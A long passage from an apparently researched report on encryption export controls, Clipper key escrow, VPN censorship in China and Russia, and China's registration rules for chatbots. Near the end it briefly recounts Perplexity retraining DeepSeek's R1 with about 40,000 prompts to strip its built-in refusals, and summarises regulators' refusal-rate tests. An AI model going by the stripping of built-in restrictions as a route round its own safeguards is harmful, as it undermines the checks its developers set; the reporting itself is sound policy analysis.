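The NSA had serious reasons for concern. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or learn from the published work that their own were weak. American cipher machines also stayed in service for decades, and new theory could shorten their useful life. But Wallerstein noted that secrecy also harmed security, because businesses without good encryption would be exposed to foreign agents who wanted to tamper with their data.

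The NSA had more success with encryption products than with research papers. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design, for the government's unclassified data. Banks and other businesses adopted it too. Declassified documents show that the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. In 1979 Inman had publicly called the allegation of tampering "totally false". The NSA also suggested changes that strengthened DES against a form of attack little known outside the agency. Inman later said the aim was a cipher that would protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country willing to make a dedicated effort.

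### The 40-bit limit

A key is a string of ones and zeros, and the simplest way to break a cipher is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker making a billion guesses a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, which would take about 834 days at the same rate. On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through.

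| Key length | Where it appeared | Time to try every key at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit from 1992 | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted | 834 days |
| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, 1998 | 585 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip, 1993 | 38 million years |

Diffie and Landau estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate cracked one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, testing 830,000 keys a second.

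The State Department treated encryption as a munition, in the same legal category as fighter aircraft. To export it, a company needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and the NSA advised on whether to grant it. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption software, agreed on an easier approval process for mass-market programs that used the ciphers RC2 or RC4 with keys of up to 40 bits. RSA Data Security owned both ciphers, so any company that used the easier process had to buy a licence from it to use them.

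The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study requested by Congress, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as probably a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without formal public comment. The chapter also shows that much depended on which of two lists a product was on.

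| | Munitions list (State Department) | Commerce list |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Must officials consider whether foreigners already sell the same thing? | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of what is on the list | No | Yes |

The munitions list did badly on four of the five questions this report asks of each episode. Its standard was vague, it had no independent appeal and no expiry date, and it cost small firms more than large ones. The controls also favoured some users. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions because officials accepted that the financial system needed it. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get strong encryption for their own use, but only under an unwritten practice, so sellers could not be sure in advance who qualified.

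No law limited the encryption Americans could use within the country. But American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, and it was expensive to market and support a strong version of a program for domestic customers and a weak one for export. Many companies, especially small ones, therefore sold the weak version to everyone. Netscape offered both, a boxed browser with 128-bit keys and a free download with 40-bit keys, and most Americans took the download.

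The effect of the export controls at home was partly deliberate. The research council concluded that the controls had two main purposes, to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what American companies developed. Diffie and Landau argue that the effect at home came to matter at least as much as the effect abroad. Diffie was a party to the dispute, but the argument is plausible, since the government could not realistically get a domestic ban through Congress and already had an export law. Officials used export law again in 2026, in a directive on AI models.

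### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. The FBI and the NSA feared that a mass market in such phones would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed using a microchip called Clipper instead. It offered strong encryption but let the police listen through key escrow, a scheme in which someone keeps a copy of each encryption key so that the state can decrypt messages.

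1. Each chip received its own permanent key in the factory. The government split a copy in two and gave one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that call. The chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
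3. The caller's chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the key for the call, locked with the chip's permanent key, together with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors or tampering). A key common to all Clipper chips locked the whole block.
4. The receiving chip verified the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
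5. Police with legal authority to tap the line used the common key to read the serial number. They obtained the two halves of that chip's permanent key, put them together, and used them to recover the key for the call.

The government's case was that law-abiding people would get better encryption than they could buy and the police would keep the wiretaps they already had. A panel of outside experts examined Skipjack and estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking it to fall to the current cost of breaking DES. (Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer, and the estimate fits computing costs that halve every eighteen months.)

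*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the objections to the Clipper chip: the government would hold the keys to private conversations, outsiders could not inspect the cipher, and only one company made the chip. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. The law did not require anyone to use Clipper, but the government planned to buy so many of the devices that the rest of the market would adopt them. Only two of the 320 public comments were favourable, but the government adopted the standard in February 1994.

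Opponents also suspected, with reason, that the government would ban other encryption next. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI had already argued for prohibiting cryptography that the police could not decrypt. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained internal documents under freedom-of-information law, concludes that the FBI wanted to make Clipper-type encryption compulsory.

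In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to use the NSA's strong cipher in Clipper without giving police access. Because the checksum was only 16 bits long, a user could generate random blocks of data and test them until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The receiving chip would accept the fake block and decrypt the message normally, but police who opened the block would find nonsense in place of the key. The search was too slow to be convenient for a live telephone call, but more practical for files and stored messages.

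Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper, but key escrow lasted about three years longer. The administration proposed versions in which private companies would hold the keys, and renamed the idea "key recovery". In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let software companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. The licences lasted six months, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. In November President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Much of the staff moved with it, and the Justice Department gained a role in decisions.

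Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Some may have joined only to get export licences. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance when he wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". In 1997 a group of cryptographers that included Diffie, Rivest and Blaze reported that adding key recovery to a system would make it less secure and more expensive. In September 1998 the government dropped the key recovery condition and let companies export 56-bit products freely, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

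### PGP and the Bernstein case

Export controls are designed for manufacturers who ship products. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He had hurried to finish it after Senator Joe Biden added language to a bill calling for government access to the plain text of communications. PGP appeared only on American sites, but copies soon reached other countries. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and a federal grand jury looked into the case. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason.

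Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. In 1994 officials had likewise told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. A judge in Washington dismissed Karn's challenge in 1996, calling the matter a political question.

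Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, got further. He had spent several years trying to get permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1995 he sued the State Department with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He argued that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it is therefore a prior restraint, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids in almost all circumstances.

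- In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that source code is speech. She also held that the arms-export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, pointing to the absence of a time limit and of any review by a judge.
- In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules, which she found "even less friendly to speech". Her order protected only Bernstein, and the government had it suspended during its appeal.
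- In May 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld her decision by a majority. In September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion.
- The rehearing never took place. The government issued new rules in January 2000 and persuaded the court that they had made the case moot.

The 1999 appeal opinion, the most famous of these rulings, therefore has no force as precedent. No higher court reversed Patel's decisions, but a district court's decisions do not bind other judges, and hers concerned rules that the government had since replaced. One appeal ruling from the period did survive, in a case that the law professor Peter Junger had brought in Ohio. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in that case that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the new export rules were constitutional.

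### Why the government gave way

Key escrow ended before the export controls did, and there is better evidence about why. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved, from NSA officials to campaigners. Most thought industry had done the most to defeat key escrow. Software companies argued that foreign customers would never buy products whose keys were available to the American government, and in 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, recalled that the papers sent to senior officials never cited the court cases as a reason to change policy. He described PGP as "background noise", since few people could use it.

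Only 11 of the 55 people approached gave interviews, and all were recalling events more than twenty years old. Lobbyists also have a motive to believe that lobbying works. But McConnell and Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, both gave industry much of the credit even though they had been on the government's side. Richard George, another NSA official, instead thought the court rulings were the main cause. Baker also said nobody had looked closely at the claim that escrow would ruin foreign sales, because nobody relied on the NSA for market research.

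The study covers key escrow, which faded away in late 1997, but not the decision to allow freer exports two years later. By then the commercial argument for freer exports had grown stronger. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost American companies between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how many foreigners would have bought American products with better encryption. Researchers at George Washington University produced more reliable evidence in June 1999. They counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing foreign encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products about as good as American ones on average.

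Congress was also close to acting. A bill to free most encryption exports, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority, and had passed all five committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September 1999, before the House could vote, the White House announced that it would make a similar change by regulation. This let officials keep the power to change the rules later, which a statute would have taken away. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

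Commercial pressure therefore looks like the main cause, and the prospect of a law best explains the timing. The courts probably mattered more than they had in 1997, since the Bernstein appeal ruling was only four months old and the government did not want the Supreme Court to take up the question. The new rules let people post source code on the internet if they notified the government, which met much of Bernstein's complaint. Civil-liberties groups had brought that case and gathered more than 50,000 signatures against Clipper, but Baker doubted that they could have won without the software companies. In this case, Yandle's coalition of moral campaigners and commercial interests removed a regulation instead of obtaining one. Unlike the Stationers' Company, the established firms opposed licensing, because it drove customers away.

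The rules of January 2000 removed key length as the main test for exports. A company could export a retail product, one sold widely and not tailored to each customer, after a single technical review that was supposed to take thirty days. Exporters still often needed a licence to sell to foreign governments, or to sell products meant to protect large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. When the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and close partners in June 2000, the United States relaxed its rules again within weeks.

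### What the controls delayed

Senior intelligence officials told the research council that they expected encryption to gradually reduce their access to communications, and that they wanted to slow the loss. The council found that the controls had slowed it to a "nontrivial" degree. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales in information technology, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs such as word processors. Foreign products made only for encryption were easier to find, but many were poor. The council read the manuals of several and found a British one that would accept a key one character long.

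Even weak encryption would have caused the agencies trouble if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot do so if it cannot read them. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept this point and say the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

The effect of the controls themselves is harder to measure. Major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not prevent. Even in the United States, where encryption was legal, few people used it, and the council thought that lack of interest explained part of the delay. Inman came to a similar view and recalled that "there was no demand" outside governments.

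FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee that encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and defended Clipper, later said that the Bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Baker replies that the harm came later, and that criminals and terrorists now benefit from mass-market encryption that nobody can break.

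Officials often argued that the public could not judge the policy without seeing secret evidence. Thirteen of the council's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the debate did not depend on classified material. According to the report's *Executive Summary* (National Academies Press), the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The council still did not recommend abolishing the controls, but it wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export and some limits to remain to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. The agencies adapted partly in secret. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a long-running effort to defeat internet encryption, which included planting weaknesses in commercial products.

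### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the damage lasted for fifteen years after the rules changed. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers included weak "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad. Public keys have to be far longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection, but the 1992 rules capped the public keys in these methods at 512 bits. Many programmers never removed these methods.

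In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter their opening messages so that the server used a 512-bit export-grade key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. By then an attacker could break such a key in hours on rented computers and read the passwords sent over the connection. When the attack became public, scans by the University of Michigan showed that more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were roughly a tenth of the million most popular sites.

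Logjam, announced that May, did the same to connections that used the key-exchange method Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Its discoverers found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable, and that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations for that number, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

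Companies had not needed the export-grade encryption methods since January 2000, so those that left them enabled share the blame. But the methods existed only because the government had demanded weaker encryption for foreigners, and in 2015 they left Americans vulnerable too.

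## Website blocking, VPN bans and chatbot registration, 1996 to 2026

After the United States freed most encryption exports in 2000, strong encryption went into ordinary software, and people in many countries began using it to read websites their governments blocked. China had laid the legal basis for its blocking system in February 1996, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, ordered that all traffic to and from foreign networks pass through gateways run by the state telecom authority. Controlling the gateways lets a government inspect traffic and block what it dislikes. The system that developed there became known as the Great Firewall.

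People usually get around website blocking with a virtual private network (VPN), a program that encrypts everything a computer or phone sends and passes it to a server, often abroad. The server decrypts the request, fetches the page and sends it back encrypted. The user's internet provider can see only a connection to one server and unreadable data, and the website receives the server's address instead of the user's. Businesses rely on VPNs to let staff reach office systems from home, so few governments ban them outright. Most try to allow business use while restricting the VPNs people use to get around blocking.

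### How states find and block VPNs

The crudest way to block a VPN is to block its server's address. Hosting companies, which rent out servers, hold internet addresses in ranges called subnets, most commonly of 256 addresses. If a censor blocks one address, the VPN operator moves to another in the same subnet. *Why VPNs in Russia go down by whole subnets* (2026), by the VPN review site VPNLab, describes how censors respond by blocking all 256 addresses at once. The operator can then no longer move to a neighbouring address, but every shop, game or company website in the subnet is blocked too.

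A censor can also look for the VPN's protocol, the fixed routine by which two machines connect. WireGuard, a popular protocol, always opens with a 148-byte message that begins the same way, so inspection equipment can recognise it without decrypting anything. VPN developers responded by scrambling the opening message as well, so the whole connection looks like random data.

In November 2021, China's Great Firewall also began to detect and block fully encrypted traffic, which looks like random noise. In a 2023 paper, Mingshi Wu and colleagues worked out the rule it used. Ordinary connections have some visible structure, such as a standard header or a run of readable characters, and the proportion of ones among their bits often differs from a half. The firewall let through connections with any of these signs and blocked the rest. Applied to all traffic, the rule would have mistakenly blocked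 about 0.6 per cent of normal connections. The censors avoided most of that damage by applying it only to the address ranges of popular hosting companies, and there to only about a quarter of connections.

Even a powerful censor therefore has to decide how much of the useful internet it will break. Other measures avoid this damage because they target people and companies instead of traffic. A government can order app stores to remove VPNs, forbid anyone to advertise or explain them, fine users, or license a few providers and block the others.

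### China's approval rule of 2017

In January 2017 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a fourteen-month campaign against unauthorised internet services. Nobody could set up or rent a cross-border connection, including a VPN, without the telecom authorities' approval. Companies could still rent international lines from the state-owned licensed carriers, but only for internal office use.

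Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. Courts punished VPN sellers severely. In December 2017 a man in Guangxi was sentenced to five and a half years in prison and fined 500,000 yuan for selling VPN access without a licence. Users mostly faced no penalty, or a small fine under the 1996 rules, which allow up to 15,000 yuan. But in 2023 it emerged that police in Chengde had confiscated about a million yuan from a programmer who had worked for a foreign client through a VPN, on the grounds that all the income was illegal.

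The ministry presented this as bringing order to the market, and the carriers did gain paying customers. But the state benefited most, because it kept foreign businesses online without giving everyone else the same access. A multinational with a legal department can apply for an approved line, but no approved category covers a student's private reading.

### Why a leaky firewall can still work

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that Chinese censorship works even though millions of people in China have used VPNs. Most of it relies on what Roberts calls friction, which makes information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to get. Someone determined to read *The New York Times* can still do so, but most people are only mildly curious and read something else. A survey of city residents in 2015 found that about 5 per cent had used a VPN to get past the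 firewall. Friction also causes less resentment than punishment does, because a slow or broken page might just be a bad connection.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much censorship in China depends on the expense and trouble of getting around it. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for eighteen months from late 2015, and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet. For four months, they also sent some of that group newsletters about foreign news outlets, and quizzes with small cash prizes that students could win only by reading articles behind the firewall.

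Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never activated the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But students who had also received the encouragement kept reading it after the prizes stopped. They learned about events that the domestic media had left out, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, and were more willing to pay for a VPN. Only a little of what they learned reached their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that, because demand was so low and information spread so slowly, the censorship system could survive even if many citizens got free access.

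The students attended a selective university during a period of fast economic growth, so the result may not carry over to older people or to a crisis. But random assignment makes the study strong evidence of cause, and its findings are relevant beyond China. Price was only part of the barrier. The students also did not know what they were missing, partly because of years of censorship.

When people do know what they are missing, blocking can backfire. On 29 September 2014, during the Hong Kong democracy protests, China blocked Instagram, which had millions of users on the mainland. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Roberts, compared what individual users did before and after the block. Roughly half of the active users it tracked stayed on Instagram, which now required a VPN. One VPN app went from outside the thousand most downloaded in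 China to the top ten almost at once. VPNs also gave access to other blocked sites, and the new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked since 2009. Most had shown no interest in politics before, but some now followed Chinese activists and read Wikipedia pages on forbidden subjects.

The two studies are consistent if demand for blocked sites depends on habit. Chen and Yang's students had never used the foreign news sites and did not want them, whereas Instagram's users had friends and photographs there. If so, a censor should block a service before it becomes part of daily life, as China did with Facebook.

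Sudden censorship does not always lead to widespread VPN use. In May 2017 Ukraine's government, at war with Russian-backed forces, banned the Russian social network VKontakte, which was then hugely popular. Yevgeniy Golovchenko found that activity fell sharply even though most users could have got round the ban, and that users with strong ties to Russia were at least as likely to drop off as the others. Fewer Ukrainians may have bothered to get round the ban because they could move to Facebook along with everyone they knew.

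Leaks in China's website blocking also matter less than they seem to, because its censors care more about preventing collective action than about stopping a few million people from reading foreign newspapers alone. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services and checked which ones were later removed. Criticism of the government often survived, while posts that might bring people together for collective action tended to disappear, whether they supported or opposed the state.

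### Russia from 2017 to December 2026

Russia let its citizens use foreign platforms for years before trying to block them, which Hobbs and Roberts's evidence suggests is the harder approach. *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, begins in November 2017, when a new law left VPNs legal but required their providers to block the same sites that Russia blocked. Providers that refused would be blocked themselves, on the orders of the regulator, Roskomnadzor. The law exempted the authorities, and also companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons. A 2018 order banned internet providers from mentioning ways to get round a block on the page telling customers that a site was blocked.

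In 2018 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging service Telegram and cut off millions of IP addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated businesses went offline while Telegram kept working. Parliament responded with the "sovereign internet" law of 2019, which required every telecom operator to install filtering boxes that Roskomnadzor controls. The regulator could then inspect and throttle traffic itself instead of relying on operators to block a list of addresses.

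After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram within a few weeks, and the review site Top10VPN recorded demand for VPNs at more than twenty times its earlier level. Such sites earn money from VPN sales, which may bias the figure, but demand clearly rose. From March 2024 the government banned publishing information on how to get round blocks, and that summer Apple removed a number of VPN apps from its Russian store. Since September 2025 Russians can be fined for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist works, and using a VPN can count as an aggravating factor in a crime. TechRadar's *Russia charges teenager for listening to a banned song using a VPN* shows how minor the offence can be.

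The measures of 2026 came faster:

- In the spring the Digital Development Ministry asked mobile operators to charge extra for foreign data above 15 gigabytes a month, at a reported 150 roubles a gigabyte. A VPN sends all its traffic abroad, even for Russian sites, so someone using 50 gigabytes would have paid 5,250 roubles on top of the normal bill.
- In the summer the government banned Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs, and TechRadar's *'The largest in history:' Russia blocks over 20 popular VPNs* reported a mass blocking.
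- From August, according to VPNLab, censors moved from single addresses to whole ranges. In the week or so after the September elections to the Duma, the lower house, ten services reported tighter restrictions, as Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) relates.
- The draft budget set aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over three years.
- In late October the ministry was considering a cap on all foreign traffic, on home connections as well as phones, which the state's own filtering boxes would enforce.

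Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* points out that the last idea would also affect people who have never used a VPN. Russian websites load fonts, images and video from foreign servers, and data between two Russian addresses sometimes travels abroad, so these people would use up part of their quota without knowing it.

Charging for foreign data would discourage its use without banning it. Uganda tried a similar measure in 2018, when it introduced a daily tax on social media. Levi Boxell and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld estimated that the tax cut the number of Twitter users who shared their location by 13 per cent, mostly poorer and less frequent users. Yet posts about collective action rose by 31 per cent, apparently because the tax angered more committed users.

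The Russian government often says its restrictions are meant to fight fraud. Telephone scams are a serious problem there, and the Bank of Russia counted 27.5 billion roubles stolen from customers' accounts in 2024. The government gave the same reason for banning voice and video calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, which Meduza's *Russia says it's fighting scammers* treats as a pretext. The restrictions do look broader than that aim requires. A scammer needs a telephone and a bank account more than a VPN, and the ban on calls helped Max, a state-backed messaging app that the government had required sellers to install on new phones. The 60-billion-rouble filtering budget also seems to fail Stigler's test of whether a cheaper rule would have met the stated aim.

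It is harder to judge whether these restrictions work. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, describes an analysis of 1.3 million messages about VPN blocking and reports that 19 addresses went down in one minute. That figure measures how fast the censor works, not how many people gave up, and VPN operators can rent new addresses. Roberts's account suggests that the share of ordinary users who stop trying is a better measure, and that a government can raise this share even if it never manages to block VPNs completely.

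### Pakistan's licences and age checks in democracies

Pakistan has tried to legitimise VPNs by licensing them. It blocked the social network X in February 2024, and many users turned to VPNs. That November the interior ministry asked the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority to block unregistered VPNs, arguing that terrorists used them, and the state's advisory council on Islamic law declared that using VPNs to reach forbidden content was contrary to Islam. After doubts arose about whether the Authority had the legal power to block them, it created a licence for VPN providers instead. A year later it announced the first licences, which went to a handful of local companies. Businesses and freelancers could register their own connections.

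Pakistan's VPN rules protect the software exporters whose foreign earnings the country needs. Private users get a VPN that hides their traffic from a café's wifi but perhaps not from the state, since Pakistani law lets the government authorise interception on telecom systems. London's printing patent holders proposed the same kind of arrangement to Elizabeth I's council in 1586, promising order if only "knowne men" could print.

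Democracies began to consider restricting VPNs as a way to protect children. On 25 July 2025 Britain's Online Safety Act began to require pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. Proton VPN, a Swiss provider, reported that British sign-ups jumped by more than 1,400 per cent, and VPNs rose to the top of Apple's British download chart. The Children's Commissioner for England called for age checks on VPNs, and in January 2026 the House of Lords voted for an amendment to stop companies supplying them to children. In the United States, a Wisconsin bill proposed requiring sites with sexual material to block VPN users, and a Michigan bill would have required internet providers to block VPNs.

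The aim here differs from Beijing's or Moscow's. Adults may lawfully see the material, legislators debate in public and courts can strike the law down. Nobody knows how many of Proton's new customers were children and how many were adults who did not want to give a pornography site their identity documents.

Child-safety restrictions on VPNs have more in common with Russia's restrictions than their supporters would like. A website cannot tell which state or country a VPN user is in, so a Wisconsin rule requiring sites to block VPN users would make them either block those users everywhere or leave Wisconsin. A VPN company that must keep out children has to learn something about its customers, and a journalist or a battered spouse may be using a VPN to avoid that. Methods that prove age without revealing a name would remove much of this objection. Without them, a child-safety law would create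 a list of VPN users that a later government could use for another purpose.

### China's registration of chatbots

Chatbots present censors with a new problem because they compose a fresh answer each time, whereas search engines lead to existing pages that officials can delete. China responded by testing chatbots before the public could use them. A Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of each of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

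The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and leave out research and companies' internal tools. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly any public chatbot, has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into numbers. In outline, a company has to do the following:

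1. Check the training data. Staff inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.
2. Build a list of at least 10,000 keywords to filter, covering 31 kinds of risk. The first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state; others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights.
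3. Write at least 2,000 test questions and put a sample of 1,000 to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. Test refusals in both directions. The model must decline at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.
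5. Send the results to the provincial office of the regulator, which passes them to Beijing. Officials may put their own questions to the model. An approved service joins a public list.

Chinese officials call the last step a filing, which usually means notifying the authorities. But the authorities can withhold this filing, and the service cannot open without it, so it works as a prior restraint. The threshold for acceptable answers is public and exact, but officials decide what counts as acceptable, and they can change their minds after a news event.

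Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces China's AI regulations partly to mid-level bureaucrats, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the technology companies, although the earlier rules began with the Communist Party's long-standing worry about online content. Debate among these groups changed the wording. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee, while the final version requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

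China's regulator had registered 302 chatbot services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Registration has not halted the industry, though the tests cost a start-up proportionately more than they cost Baidu. Foreign companies were the clearest losers. The 2024 standard required anyone building on another company's model to use a registered one, which in practice meant a Chinese one. Apple chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

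Since then the requirements have grown. The technical standard became a national one in November 2025. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a new Article 20 in the amended Cybersecurity Law that puts AI governance into statute. It also notes that a comprehensive AI law is on the legislature's agenda but has no published draft. Rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI followed in July 2026. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, reads these as a move from broad principles to detailed operating requirements. Some large platforms suspended role-playing characters while they reviewed the requirements, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Financial regulators were drafting guidelines that would require banks and insurers to file their use of outside models with the internet regulator.

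### Who blocks foreign chatbots

China's firewall blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not offer it there. Within three months of ChatGPT's launch, Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to give customers access to it, according to Nikkei Asia.

OpenAI does not serve Russia either, but the Russian government has so far declined to ban foreign AI. Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the planned law contained no prohibitions, was meant to stimulate demand for Russian products, and would let private companies use what they liked. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes the law the Duma passed in July. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops and controls throughout its life, in Russian data centres. A "national" model may include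 foreign open-source parts. Both must respect traditional moral and spiritual values, and the government may require state systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models. Existing systems have until September 2032 to comply if they keep their data in Russia.

The law is industrial policy that includes a content rule. It is much milder than Russia's treatment of VPNs, perhaps because Russia needs foreign AI models more than it needs blocked services such as Instagram. But it lets ministers close whole sectors to foreign AI later, and Russian developers will have an interest in asking them to do so.

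Other governments have blocked individual chatbots over specific faults. Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI changed how it informed users about their data, and acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. These orders differ from the Chinese block mainly in that they named a fault the company could correct.

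### Why Beijing allows open-weight releases

Given this record, China's treatment of open-weight models looks odd. Anyone can download such a model, modify it and run it on their own machines, where no official sees their questions. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have released a series of capable open-weight models, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open source and openness. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, cautions against reading too much into that call. His *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that Xi called for security and controllability in the next of his four "views" on AI, and that Chinese law habitually pairs development with security without settling which comes first.

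The simplest explanation is that China benefits greatly from the releases. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and undercut expensive American competitors while Washington restricts China's access to chips. They bring start-ups attention, investors and recruits. They also help companies that are short of chips, because other people run the models on their own hardware.

Although many observers expected the Party to fear dissidents with private chatbots, Webster doubts that this worries officials much, because reaching a large audience in China still means going through platforms that verify identity and monitor posts. The strongest models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and they come with some political restrictions built in. Those restrictions are weak protection. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's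 R1 that it had retrained, with about 40,000 prompts, to answer questions the original avoided. The rest of Webster's argument fits King, Pan and Roberts's finding that the censors care most about people acting together, since a private chatbot helps one person to read and think.

Security concerns are more likely to trigger a change of policy. Webster thinks a model good enough at hacking might prompt one, as might a demonstration that a model had helped someone make a biological weapon. Even then, officials could ask for safer training data or stronger refusals before banning open releases. Chinese experts told Webster that unforeseen dangers would probably appear in American models first, roughly six months ahead, which gives Beijing time to react and a reason to wait. But the warning has to come before a model's release, because officials can't recall a model once people have downloaded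 it.

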